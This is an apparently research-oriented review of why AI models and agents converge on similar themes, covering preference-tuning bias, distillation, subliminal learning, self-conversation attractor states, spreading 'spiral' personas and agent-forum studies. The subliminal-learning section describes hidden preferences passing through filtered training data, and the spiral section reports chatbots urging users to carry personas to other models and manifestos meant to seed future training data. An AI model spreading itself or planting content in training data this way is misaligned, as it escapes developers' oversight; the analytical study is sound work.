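The evidence for pretraining still comes from one kind of task and five topics, and all the tuning experiments used a single 8B model with about a thousand examples. Fortier and colleagues inferred that pretraining is the source because their own tuning examples could not have been, but they didn't trace the images back to the pretraining text. Their preliminary check suggested that how often an image appears in that text does not by itself predict which topics converge.

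### Raters who prefer the familiar

The rival account traces the similarity to the people who rate the answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and to judge it truer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this preference, which they call typicality bias, enters the ratings that developers use for preference tuning.

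To test whether raters favor typical answers, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness score. The researchers estimated how typical each answer was from the probability that a pretrained model gave it. Raters found the more typical answers more helpful, and the result held with two different pretrained models. Some of this preference may not be bias, because a clumsy or badly organized answer is both less probable and less helpful, even if it is correct.

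A short derivation shows what such a bias does to a model. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y before preference tuning, and suppose that the reward for an answer is its true quality q(y) plus a bonus for being typical:

r(y) = q(y) + α log p(y)

The number α is the strength of the bias. Preference tuning looks for new probabilities π(y) that earn a high reward without moving too far from the old ones. It therefore maximizes the average, over answers drawn from π, of

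r(y) − β log(π(y) / p(y))

The second term is a penalty for departing from p, and β sets its weight. This average equals a constant minus β times a measure of how far π is from the distribution proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β). It is highest when the two coincide, so that distribution is the solution. Substituting the formula for r(y) turns the typicality bonus into an extra power of p(y):

π(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(q(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

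If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. This leaves the old probability raised to the power γ, where γ is above 1 whenever raters have any typicality bias. A power above 1 shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones.

Suppose a model has three equally good images for time, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The agreement rate between two copies rises from 0.38 to 0.64, although the images and their ranking haven't changed. Lowering the temperature to one third would have the same effect if it applied to whole answers instead of single tokens.

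Zhang and colleagues estimate α at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with the other. These values can't be used directly in the formula because they relate HelpSteer's helpfulness scale to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer and the developer's own reward scale. The ratings therefore support the direction of the effect, but don't establish how large γ is for any real assistant.

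Some developers use models as raters, which may not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that model judges prefer text they can easily predict. The paper itself reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes what it prefers as a judge. This is evidence against a runaway loop in which each generation of judges prefers more typical text than the last.

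### Evidence on what post-training removes

Random numbers are a convenient test of the formula because no number is a better answer than another. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked pretrained and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The pretrained models' answers were spread fairly evenly, though 7 was the most common. The tuned versions chose 7 even more often, and Meta's own assistant version chose it most of the time. Of the tuned versions, the one with only instruction tuning came closest to an even spread.

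Predictability can be a disadvantage when an opponent can exploit it. West and Potts also had the models play rock, paper, scissors against a program that had access to the probability of each move. The pretrained 70B model lost 49% of the rounds, and Meta's assistant version lost 67%.

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tried to isolate the effect of preference tuning by comparing five pairs of 7B models. In most pairs, the models differed mainly in whether they had been preference-tuned. Each model simulated a group of people who matched words with colors and judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. The preference-tuned models generally produced less varied groups, with some exceptions among the Gemma models. But the effect was small compared with the gap between models and people. In the color task, preference tuning lowered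 the diversity score by about half a point. People scored 15.8 on the same scale, and every model scored lower than that, with or without preference tuning.

Zhang and colleagues had Tülu 3 70B and its pretrained model continue poems, and measured the variety of the continuations as one minus their similarity. Variety was 45.4% in the pretrained model, 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. Typicality bias in preference ratings can explain the second drop, but not the first and larger one, which happened before the model was trained on any such ratings.

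How much each training stage changes the variety of a model's outputs also depends on the training examples. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of OLMo 3 7B that start from the same pretrained model. They tested each version on 15 tasks, including math, coding, summaries and stories, and measured the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

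| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from the worked solutions of only two other models and immediately lost most of its variety, which left little for preference tuning to remove. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model but learned from a broader mixture of data, and it regained much of the lost variety before losing it again in preference tuning. RL-Zero skipped both the training on worked solutions and the preference tuning, and it stayed almost as varied as the pretrained model, so reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't have to narrow a model much.

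Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than a tenth of the loss remained on one coding test. On a test of following exact instructions, 83% remained, so the model's correct answers had also become less varied there. The stories by Think and Instruct were much more alike than the pretrained model's, but a model acting as judge preferred them more than 97% of the time.

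Other results differ on which training stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that instruction tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the examples.

The two accounts mostly answer different questions. Fortier and colleagues address where a model's favorites come from, and Zhang and colleagues why those favorites come to dominate. The formula has no effect without favorites, because raising equal probabilities to a power leaves them equal. The preference for the number 7 fits both accounts, since it was mild in the pretrained model and tuning made it strong. The accounts do disagree about how much each stage contributes, and the answer seems to vary with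 the model and its training examples. Some of the original variety also remains after tuning, since Zhang and colleagues recovered about two thirds of it in the poem test by asking for several answers with their probabilities.

### Why models from different developers agree

Sharpening always makes copies of one model more alike, unless the model gives every answer the same probability, but it can make different models less alike. Suppose a second model gives the three images probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so that its most likely image is the first model's second most likely. Before tuning, the two models pick the same image 34% of the time. Cubing and rescaling both sets of probabilities lowers this to 27%. Preference tuning makes different developers' models more alike only if the models already tend toward the same answers, or if the tuning pushes them toward the same answers.

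Language models give similar answers partly because they are trained on overlapping web text. This overlap would explain why three pretrained models all compared doubt to a shadow, but not why they disagreed about nostalgia.

Developers also train their models on output from other developers' models. Training a "student" model to reproduce a "teacher" model's output is called distillation, and the teacher's answers are a form of synthetic data, or model-generated training data. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the Think version of OLMo 3 was trained on answers from Alibaba's QwQ and from DeepSeek-R1, and the examples for the Instruct version came partly from three of OpenAI's GPT models. If a teacher compares time to a river in nine answers out of ten, about nine in ten of the student's training examples will contain that comparison. The student can therefore learn to favor the same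 answers as its teacher before any rater has compared the student's own answers.

#### Elias in the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to find out why different language models write similar stories. They collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, using simple requests such as "Write a story". At least one of eleven words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half mentioned a lighthouse.

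The name Elara was practically absent from a collection of 2,700 recent novels, so the models' habit of using it doesn't come from ordinary fiction. It appeared about once per million words in the fiction from OLMo 3's web data, 108 times per million in the stories in its post-training data, and 1,221 times per million in the stories that the four models wrote. These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that post-training only brings out habits from human writing. They are compatible with the sandwich experiment, though, where a new image took hold after a handful of repeats.

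Even in the post-training data, only about 3,000 of 79,000 stories contained any of the eleven words. The share was 3.0% of the stories for instruction tuning, 8.0% of those for preference tuning and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that these small post-training datasets have a large influence, and that other developers used the same preference data. They also suggest that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave harmless stories about lighthouse keepers.

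These explanations remain untested. Hamilton and Mimno could inspect only OLMo 3's training data, and they didn't retrain the model without the lighthouse stories to see whether Elias would disappear. None of these studies pretrained the same model with and without chatbot text, which would show how many of the favorites come from people. They also didn't train two models on different web text but the same tuning data, or the reverse, to find out whether web text or tuning data does more to make developers' models alike.

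Post-training can also make models differ. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that models from different developers vary widely in how often they use em dashes, and that Llama models produce none. It attributes the tendency to training text and its strength to post-training. This may be why different developers' models can produce similar ideas and still be easy to tell apart by style.

### Subliminal learning

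Distillation can pass on more than the content of the answers. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher's preference from data that seems unrelated to it, and named the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They remove every answer that contains anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. In some cases, the student answers "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favorite animal.

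Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Training such a student to imitate any of the teacher's output tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, so it also picks up the teacher's other preferences. In their experiments, preferences did not transfer between models that had started from different weights.

Later work found that a shared starting model makes the effect far stronger but is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with small pretrained models that shared some features but not others. They counted how many students ended up favoring the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did. When the teacher and student were copies of a small model called Pythia, 97% of the students did so, with a median gain of 35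 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the settings of LoRA and vanished when they updated all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. After training, one student named its teacher's favorite animal, the wolf, in 50% of answers with matching instructions but in only 13% with no instructions, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues did get the effect while updating all the weights, but their model had only 160 million weights, so the two results may not conflict.

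This matters most for agents whose models are closely related. A developer that trains a new version on the output of an older one, starting from the same pretrained model, could pass on preferences that no filter would catch. Preferences pass less readily between different developers' models, at least when the training data is numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences did pass between model families through ordinary text, even after the researchers had filtered it, but text can carry hints of a preference that numbers can't. If one developer's model is trained on stories from another's and both write about lighthouses, the simplest explanation is that the training stories contained lighthouses.

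## Do agents that have never met take up the same themes?

An agent that runs for hours has to choose what to write about, whereas fifty copies of a model asked for a metaphor are given the topic. If several isolated agents take up the same theme, they can't have picked it up from one another, so it must come from the model, the instructions or something else they share.

### An agent without a task

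In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no task. Each agent ran for ten cycles and ended each one by writing a private note, which the software fed into the next cycle. It could also save memories and send messages to a human operator, who kept the replies short. In the instructions, Szeider described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it existed in cycles and could do what it wanted.

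Szeider ran six models three times each, read the logs and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In the first, the agent gave itself a project. In one run of OpenAI's o3, the agent started from ant colonies, devised a search algorithm in which simulated ants also leave a warning scent, wrote the code and spent the last cycle looking for bugs in it. In the second pattern, the agent ran experiments on itself. In one Gemini run, it predicted its own first action in the next cycle, got it wrong and redesigned the experiment. In the third, the agent philosophized about its own nature. In one Claude Opus run, it went from the Ship of Theseus to theories of consciousness.

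| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agreement rate can also be calculated for patterns instead of answers. Two runs of the same model fell into the same pattern in 11 of 18 pairs (61%), compared with 37 of 135 pairs (27%) for runs of different models. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs. If the 18 pattern labels were assigned at random, a given model would get three matching labels about 9% of the time, but half of the models had three matching labels.

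The exact figures deserve less trust, because Szeider sorted the runs into categories drawn from those same runs. The second and third patterns both concern the agent itself, and another reader might have merged them. Two runs of the same model would then match 89% of the time, and two runs of different models 44%. Runs of the same model would still match more often, but how consistent a model looks depends heavily on how the categories are defined.

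Szeider also set the temperature between 0 and 0.2, which leaves little randomness. Three runs at that setting are closer to one run repeated than to three independent samples, so they probably overstate how consistent the same models would be at ordinary settings. (Grok varied even at 0. Commercial services aren't perfectly repeatable at that setting, and the operator's replies could differ too.)

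The operator is a more awkward problem because the same source of influence was present in every run. The operator told the Gemini agent that the point was to observe "what emerges" when an agent is free, and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic. In the Opus run, the operator's remark about being mortal led directly to the agent's closing theme, that limits create meaning. Opus, Sonnet and Gemini, the models that always turned inward, sent the operator an average of five to eight messages per run, while the other three models averaged fewer than three. The most introspective runs therefore had the most human input, although how often an agent writes to its operator also depends on the model.

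All the agents had the same instructions, so the wording cannot explain why GPT-5 built things while Opus philosophized. But it may well explain why the agents in 11 of the 18 runs took themselves as a subject, since the instructions told them that they exist in cycles, with memories that persist between them.

To separate the effect of the model from that of the text an agent has accumulated, Szeider continued each history after the tenth cycle with each of the six models and asked the model to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (like a human's). On the same 18 histories, GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.6 and Sonnet 4's 6.9. The history also affected the ratings, as Grok rated itself 1.0 after its own runs but 9.3 after Sonnet's. The ratings are weak evidence about whether any model has experiences, but they show that a theme in an agent's memory can carry over to a different model.

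### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had two copies of it talk to each other, using opening prompts such as "You have complete freedom". The company described the results in the model's system card, a report on tests and risks.

The two copies read each other's messages, so each constantly influences the other within a conversation. Separate conversations don't influence each other and share only the model, the opening and the rest of the set-up. Themes should therefore be counted by conversation, with thirty turns about consciousness in one transcript treated as a single observation. If the same theme appears in 200 transcripts, it needs a common cause.

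In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or to their own existence. Writers often apply this figure to the stranger material that came later. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), for example, applies it to the whole progression from philosophy through mutual gratitude to messages made of symbols. Anthropic says only that "most" of the conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness by the thirtieth turn, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. In the card, Anthropic calls this ending the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says that nobody trained the model toward it on purpose. An attractor state is an ending that conversations reach from many starting points.

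In 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. The averages for emoji are less reliable. A spiral emoji appeared 15 times per transcript on average, but only 33 transcripts contained it, and a single transcript with 2,725 uses accounts for 13.6 of the 15. The researcher who ran the experiments said in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* (2025) that "every one of these conversations seemed to follow a very similar pattern", with differences in flavor and in exactly where they ended.

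*The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Alexander, 2025) suggests that a model used mostly for code and email can end up on spiritual themes because a small bias grows over the conversation. As Ko and Geiping summarize the idea, each copy returns a slightly intensified version of what the other wrote. If every reply were 10% more spiritual than the one before, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as spiritual as the starting point (1.1 to the power of 30). On this account, the end of the conversation shows the direction of the model's bias but greatly exaggerates its size, and a single answer might show almost no trace of it.

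Two other results in the card fit this account. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after discussing consciousness and thanking each other but before saying anything spiritual. Even when automated tests gave the model particular tasks or roles, some of them harmful, instead of an empty prompt, about 13% of the conversations reached the state within 50 turns.

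#### Newer versions of Claude

The spiritual ending disappeared in later models. Anthropic compared seven models for the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, running 200 conversations of 30 turns for each and using several wordings of the opening. According to the summary *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, 32% of the conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 still ended in bliss, but from version 4.5 onward other habits had completely replaced this ending.

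| Model | Most common topic | Most common ending |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself, 50% | Single emoji, 65% |
| Opus 4.6 | Whether their words are a performance, 46% | Single emoji, 57% |
| Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, 50% | Circular talk about being unable to stop, 55% |

This comparison is stronger evidence than the original finding. One developer gave the same kinds of opening to all seven models, and the endings differed by version. Neither the openings nor anything common to all language models can explain that difference, which leaves the training of each version as the explanation. An operator who upgrades a group of agents may therefore change the themes they drift toward without editing any persona files.

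The two cards again show how much the results depend on how conversations are sorted. The original card reports consciousness in 90 to 100% of Opus 4's conversations, while in the later card it is the model's most common topic at only about 35%. These figures needn't conflict, because the original card counts every conversation that explored the theme at all, while the later one appears to give each conversation one main topic.

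### Does the opening decide the ending?

If every run begins with nearly the same words, those words might explain why the runs share themes. The post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026) describes 30-turn conversations between two copies of the same model, repeated for many models and with five different openings. GPT-5.2 tended to design procedures and revise them in successive numbered versions. Claude models drifted toward goodbyes and silence, and Grok toward word salad. The author found that these endings were roughly consistent across the five openings.

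The five openings were close to paraphrases, however ("Feel free to pursue whatever you want" is typical), and a reader objected that they all sound "vaguely hippie-ish". That is a fair complaint about the spiritual endings, but it fits GPT-5.2 less well. The author had already told copies of that model to talk about climbing, and they began with training advice and ended by repeatedly sending each other the line "Grades are local". The author then banned frameworks, version numbers, code and decision trees, but by turn 22 one copy was still asking the other to pick two words from fixed lists so that it could prescribe a ten-minute task. The conversation stayed on climbing only when the author combined the ban with the climbing topic. It did so in all three runs, but the copies still analyzed a slipping foot like engineers tracing a fault. These changes affected the model's choice of subject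 more than its manner. The author judged this by reading a handful of runs, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Some models have no characteristic ending. The finished OLMo 3 models talked about varied subjects, and some of their conversations became endless farewells. Earlier training checkpoints behaved very differently from one another. At one point in instruction tuning, all five conversations got stuck repeating the same text word for word. Preference tuning made the conversations more varied, although it usually makes single answers less varied. Late in reinforcement learning, four of the five ended in short meditative lines about waiting and being present. Five conversations per checkpoint is a very small sample, but it's enough to show that a Claude-like ending can appear in another developer's model. A single model can also have several endings. Ko and Geiping cite Bricknell's *Mapping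 LLM Attractor States* (2026), which found distinct clusters in DeepSeek-V3 that the opening conversation predicted.

Ko and Geiping ran a more systematic test. Two copies of a model debated each of 20 contested topics, usually for 20 turns, with one copy in favor and the other against. Every model got the same opening for a given topic. They turned each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so that replies would not look alike just because they shared a topic. In their plots, all the models' replies start in the same region and then separate by model. The same happened when both copies had a neutral role, and repeated runs of selected settings ended in similar places.

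Their main score for this separation is weaker than it looks. For a model A, and the other model B whose final replies are nearest, it is

S = (average squared distance between A's and B's final replies) / (spread of A)

where the spread is the average squared distance of A's final replies from their own center. The eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and Ko and Geiping take any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two groups of points always equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centers. Dividing by the spread of A gives

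S = 1 + (spread of B / spread of A) + (distance between centers)² / (spread of A)

This score cannot fall below 1. Two models with identical final replies would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2.

Better evidence comes from a judge model that rated the replies for eight traits from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, and the next highest model averaged 0.12. Nvidia's Nemotron averaged 0.84 for agreement and Grok 4.1 averaged 0.12, although both had debated the same topics from the same openings.

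### Spirals and recursion in 2025

In the spring of 2025, users of several chatbots began reporting that their chatbot had "awakened". The texts they posted were oddly alike, full of spirals, recursion (used loosely for anything self-referential), flames and alchemical symbols. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, examined hundreds of Reddit accounts, recorded 115 cases and guessed that there were at least 2,000 in all. The chatbots had no contact with each other, but their users often did, so the users may have spread the themes.

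Much of the evidence points to GPT-4o, then a standard model in ChatGPT, where the vast majority of the cases began. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few after that, and a sudden rise at the start of April, just after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on March 27. Cases became noticeably rarer in August, when OpenAI withdrew the model for a few days. Copying among users doesn't easily explain why the rise followed the update so closely.

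But users were clearly copying these personas. They shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out such a persona, and "spores", longer files that let a particular persona continue elsewhere. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT's next model, GPT-5, and about half of them worked. The personas that turned up on other companies' chatbots had nearly always started on ChatGPT, and often the chatbot itself had suggested the move. One commenter reported getting the same persona from Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi with a single prompt. *Persona Parasitology* likewise describes these personas as spreading between users and models. Similar texts from different chatbots may therefore come from a single text that users copied from one chatbot to another.

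Lopez thinks that the major themes arose independently in most cases, and points to users who were upset to find others posting what they took to be their own insights. But people who have absorbed an idea from a forum can also believe that they thought of it themselves, so these reactions don't show whether the themes arose independently. The cases were also bound to resemble each other, because Lopez looked for accounts that fit a pattern.

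Claude offers a cleaner comparison. Lopez regards its bliss state as the same phenomenon, and a commenter noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was probably trained on nothing written after January 2025, before the craze began. If so, its training text can't have included the ChatGPT spirals of April. Both models could still have drawn on older writing. Commenters mention occult books and earlier online experiments with AI personas, and one quotes a 2023 passage in which a Llama 2 model breaks off a story to describe its own workings. Nobody in the discussion traced the themes to any training text. The spiral emoji appears in only a sixth of the Claude transcripts, so the resemblance may be mostly a general mystical tone.

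Isolated runs of GPT-4o are more informative. In the comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a reader whom another calls Adele (presumably Lopez) connected two copies of the model and got long plans for consulting stakeholders in education. The other reader ran about 30 such conversations and saw no spiral persona in any of them. But when Adele connected an existing spiral persona to a GPT-4o with no persona description, the latter replied in the same hushed style, including its symbols. She found such personas very hard to produce in a test but reliable once present.

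The most likely account therefore combines the explanations. GPT-4o was unusually likely to continue the theme but seldom started it by itself in a bare test. The theme started from a seed or from long chats with a person drawn to the subject, and tests with two copies don't reproduce such chats. According to Lopez, many of the manifestos that users posted are explicitly meant to enter the training data of future models. If developers train on them, new models could produce spirals without a seed, and a theme that people once carried from chatbot to chatbot would have become part of the models' shared prior.

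## How much of the sameness on agent forums comes from shared models?

Moltbook agents read each other's posts, so the results from isolated copies don't carry over directly. When thousands of agents there write about consciousness, or call their owner "my human", the cause may be their models, the platform's instructions, other agents' posts or the people who run them. Several research teams have measured how alike the forum's posts are, but it is harder to work out which of these explanations their measurements support.

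### Five topics on two forums

Goyal and colleagues compared agents on Moltbook with people on Reddit in five communities that have the same name on both sites: consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and offmychest, where Reddit users post confessions and personal troubles. They collected 73,899 posts and comments by 5,042 agents and 189,838 by 81,083 Reddit users, all from January 27 to February 9, 2026.

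As a group, the agents wrote differently from people. Their posts used first-person singular words such as "I" 72% less often and negative emotion words 64% less often, but used "we" about twice as often. They contained almost no slang or swearing. A classifier using such features together with vocabulary distinguished Moltbook texts from Reddit texts 95.2% of the time, and it still scored between 89% and 95% on a community absent from its training data. Agents with different owners, writing on different subjects, therefore share a recognizable style. A shared model would explain that, but so would similar persona files or the common skill file.

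Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the communities resemble each other, using a second classifier that had to name the community a text came from. It was right 60.3% of the time on Moltbook and 74.1% on Reddit. They traced the lower accuracy on Moltbook to agents that post in several communities and write similarly in each, rather than to a few shared models bringing the same vocabulary to every subject. About a third of the agents (33.8%) had posted in at least two of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of the Reddit users. When the researchers kept only authors who had posted in a single community, the classifier was more accurate on Moltbook than on Reddit.

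| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Community identified, all authors | 60.3% | 74.1% |
| Community identified, single-community authors | 80.2% | 73.5% |
| Vocabulary overlap, all authors | 0.340 | 0.221 |
| Vocabulary overlap, single-community authors | 0.194 | 0.253 |

(Vocabulary overlap compares two communities' lists of their 200 most distinctive words. It is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either.)

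The low figure of 60.3% therefore comes largely from individual agents repeating themselves in several places, which is different from many agents acting alike. The 80.2% doesn't prove variety, though, because the classifier would recognize the trading community more easily if every agent in it wrote the same post. The test shows that agents write differently about different topics, but it can't show whether two agents write differently about the same topic, which the experiments with isolated models measured.

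The classifier may also have learned to recognize agents instead of topics. If a prolific agent posts only about trading and its texts are split between the training and test data, the classifier can identify the community from that agent's writing habits.

### Recognizable agents and a crowd in the middle

Agents are easy to recognize from their writing. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to attribute texts to one of 50 authors, and it was right 89.6% of the time for agents and 45.8% for people. The busiest agents post far more than the busiest people, which gives the classifier more text to learn from, so the researchers repeated the test with the same number of texts from every author.

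| Texts per author | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| 25 | 82.3% | 37.3% |
| 50 | 87.3% | 44.9% |

Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The gap also remained when the classifier saw only eight measures of style, such as sentence length and the rate of questions, instead of words. Accuracy fell to 48.6% for agents and 14.7% for people.

A shared model can't produce this result by itself. If the 50 agents ran on five models, ten agents on each, a classifier that recognized the model perfectly but nothing else could only guess among ten agents for each text, and would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy of 80% or more requires other differences between agents, which could come from persona files, memories, assigned tasks or posting scripts.

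But agents are easy to recognize partly because each one writes so consistently. An agent's texts varied 36% less in length than a person's, and its sentences 30% less. The 50 agents in the volume-controlled test were also the most active, so they may not be typical. When Goyal and colleagues plotted the style of the 1,434 agents with at least five texts, most fell into one tight cluster, with a minority scattered far outside it. Reddit users were spread more evenly. The plot suggests that most agents on the forum write in much the same style and a few stand out sharply, though two-dimensional plots can mislead, as the dispute over metaphors for time showed.

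So the same population can look uniform or varied, depending on whether one looks at the many agents that resemble each other or at the outliers. One would expect a shared model to produce this resemblance, but thin persona files combined with a common skill file would produce it too.

### Consciousness and confession

Two communities can use the same words to mean different things. To compare meanings, Goyal and colleagues chose 15 concepts for each topic, such as "qualia" for consciousness and "grief" for offmychest. They turned each passage that used a concept into an embedding, averaged the embeddings for each forum, and measured the distance between the two averages.

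| Community | Distance between agents and people |
|---|---|
| Offmychest | 0.345 |
| Philosophy | 0.236 |
| Technology | 0.169 |
| Consciousness | 0.077 |
| Trading | 0.076 |

Agents discussed consciousness in nearly the same terms as people did. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to training text, which contains a lot of philosophy of mind. Its vocabulary is abstract and fairly standard, so an agent can reproduce it without having anything personal to report.

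Confessional posts draw on the writer's own life. Reddit posts about grief are usually written in the first person and mention the writer's family and past, but Moltbook agents seldom write that way. Agents also used emotional terms more uniformly than people did. The average distance of a passage from its forum's center was 0.443 for agents and 0.516 for people.

Training text alone doesn't explain this second result well, because the web is also full of confessions. The later training that turns a model into an assistant may discourage it from claiming a private life, and an agent's circumstances give it little to say about therapy or divorce. Goyal and colleagues tested neither explanation. They also had only one community for emotional disclosure, so the gap might be specific to that community.

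Prolific authors account for part of the differences. When the researchers capped each author at three passages per concept, the distance fell from 0.317 to 0.253 for offmychest and from 0.221 to 0.125 for philosophy. The starting values differ slightly from the table because this check used a sample of passages. The distance for consciousness barely changed, from 0.080 to 0.075, so a few prolific agents don't explain the close match there.

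Forum data and isolated runs agree most clearly on the theme of consciousness. Agents with no contact with each other often turned to the subject, and agents on the forum write about it much as their training text does. The theme can therefore appear without spreading from agent to agent, though reading a feed full of such posts could still make it more common.

### Talking past one another

If agents paid little attention to each other's posts, there would be few chances for contagion. In *Interaction Theater*, Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) examined this using about 800,000 posts and 3.5 million comments from the forum's first three weeks. For roughly 50,000 comments, they counted the words each comment shared with the post above it, leaving out common words like "the", and compared this with the comment's overlap with ten random posts. About 65% of these comments contained no words that distinguished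 the post above them from the random ones.

A comment can address a post without repeating its words, so Shekkizhar and Earle checked for this with embeddings. In 56% of the pairs, the comment and post shared no content words, but 29% of those comments were still recognizably about their post. About 40% of all comments (0.56 × 0.71) therefore had no link to the post by either test.

Agents rarely talked back and forth. Only 5% of comments replied to another comment, and the rest responded separately to the original post. The replies were more relevant than the responses to posts, with only 27% sharing no content words with the comment they answered. Agents can evidently respond to each other when they are given a specific message to answer, but the format seldom puts them in that situation.

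Later comments also contained a smaller share of new words. In threads with at least five comments, an average of 32.3% of the words in the 15th comment were new to the thread, compared with 9.7% in the 30th. Shekkizhar and Earle take this as a sign that additional agents mostly produce variations on what others have said. We would expect this decline if the commenters shared a prior, but human conversations run out of new words too. Because the study has no human threads for comparison, it shows that the agents' comments become redundant but can't show whether they are more redundant than people's.

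Individual agents did vary what they wrote. For two thirds of those with at least ten comments, the agent's own comments had little in common with one another, as measured by how much their overlap helped a compression program shrink them. An agent can vary its comments from post to post and still write much the same things as other agents on the forum.

#### No drift toward a common center

If agents picked up habits from each other, their posts should gradually become more alike, so Li and colleagues tracked similarity over time. They turned each post into an embedding and averaged the embeddings for each day. The daily averages soon became almost identical from one day to the next, while the similarity between individual posts stayed low. Each post's similarity to its ten closest neighbors on the same day rose during the first three days and then leveled off. The early rise may only reflect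 the growing number of posts, because a post has closer neighbors when there are more to choose from.

The researchers then followed individual agents over time. The first of three tests compared the earlier and later halves of each agent's posts and found that agents were as likely to move away from the forum's average as toward it. The second divided each agent's history into blocks of ten posts and checked whether each block resembled the most upvoted posts of the previous block more than the least upvoted. It did so no more than when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

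In the third and most direct test, Li and colleagues compared each post an agent had commented on with the agent's previous 20 posts and its next 20. If the post had influenced the agent, the later posts should have been closer to it. On average they were not, and the result was much the same for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

This is good evidence against a slow, general convergence, and it supports explanations based on what each agent brings with it, whether its model or its persona file. It is weaker evidence of how alike the agents were to begin with. Two random posts on a forum usually have different subjects, so their similarity will be low even if every agent would write the same thing about the same subject. Averages over 20 posts can also miss the spread of one phrase or running joke. Agents also read many posts that they don't comment on.

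### Where agents do affect one another

Some things on the forum, such as the word "Crustafarian", are very unlikely to have come from a shared prior. The word means a follower of a lobster-themed religion that appeared there. According to *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, more than 521 agents in over 80 communities used it. The forum's crustacean imagery may have led a few agents to the same pun independently, but hundreds of them must have read it somewhere or learned it from their owners. The word spread more widely than its original meaning. Early on it appeared near terms for the cult's own tenets, and later near general religious words such as "scripture" and "taoism".

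*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest case for social influence. The study followed about 148,000 agents through the forum's first month and reports community norms, responses to upvotes and the spread of hostility. Each finding has some support, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

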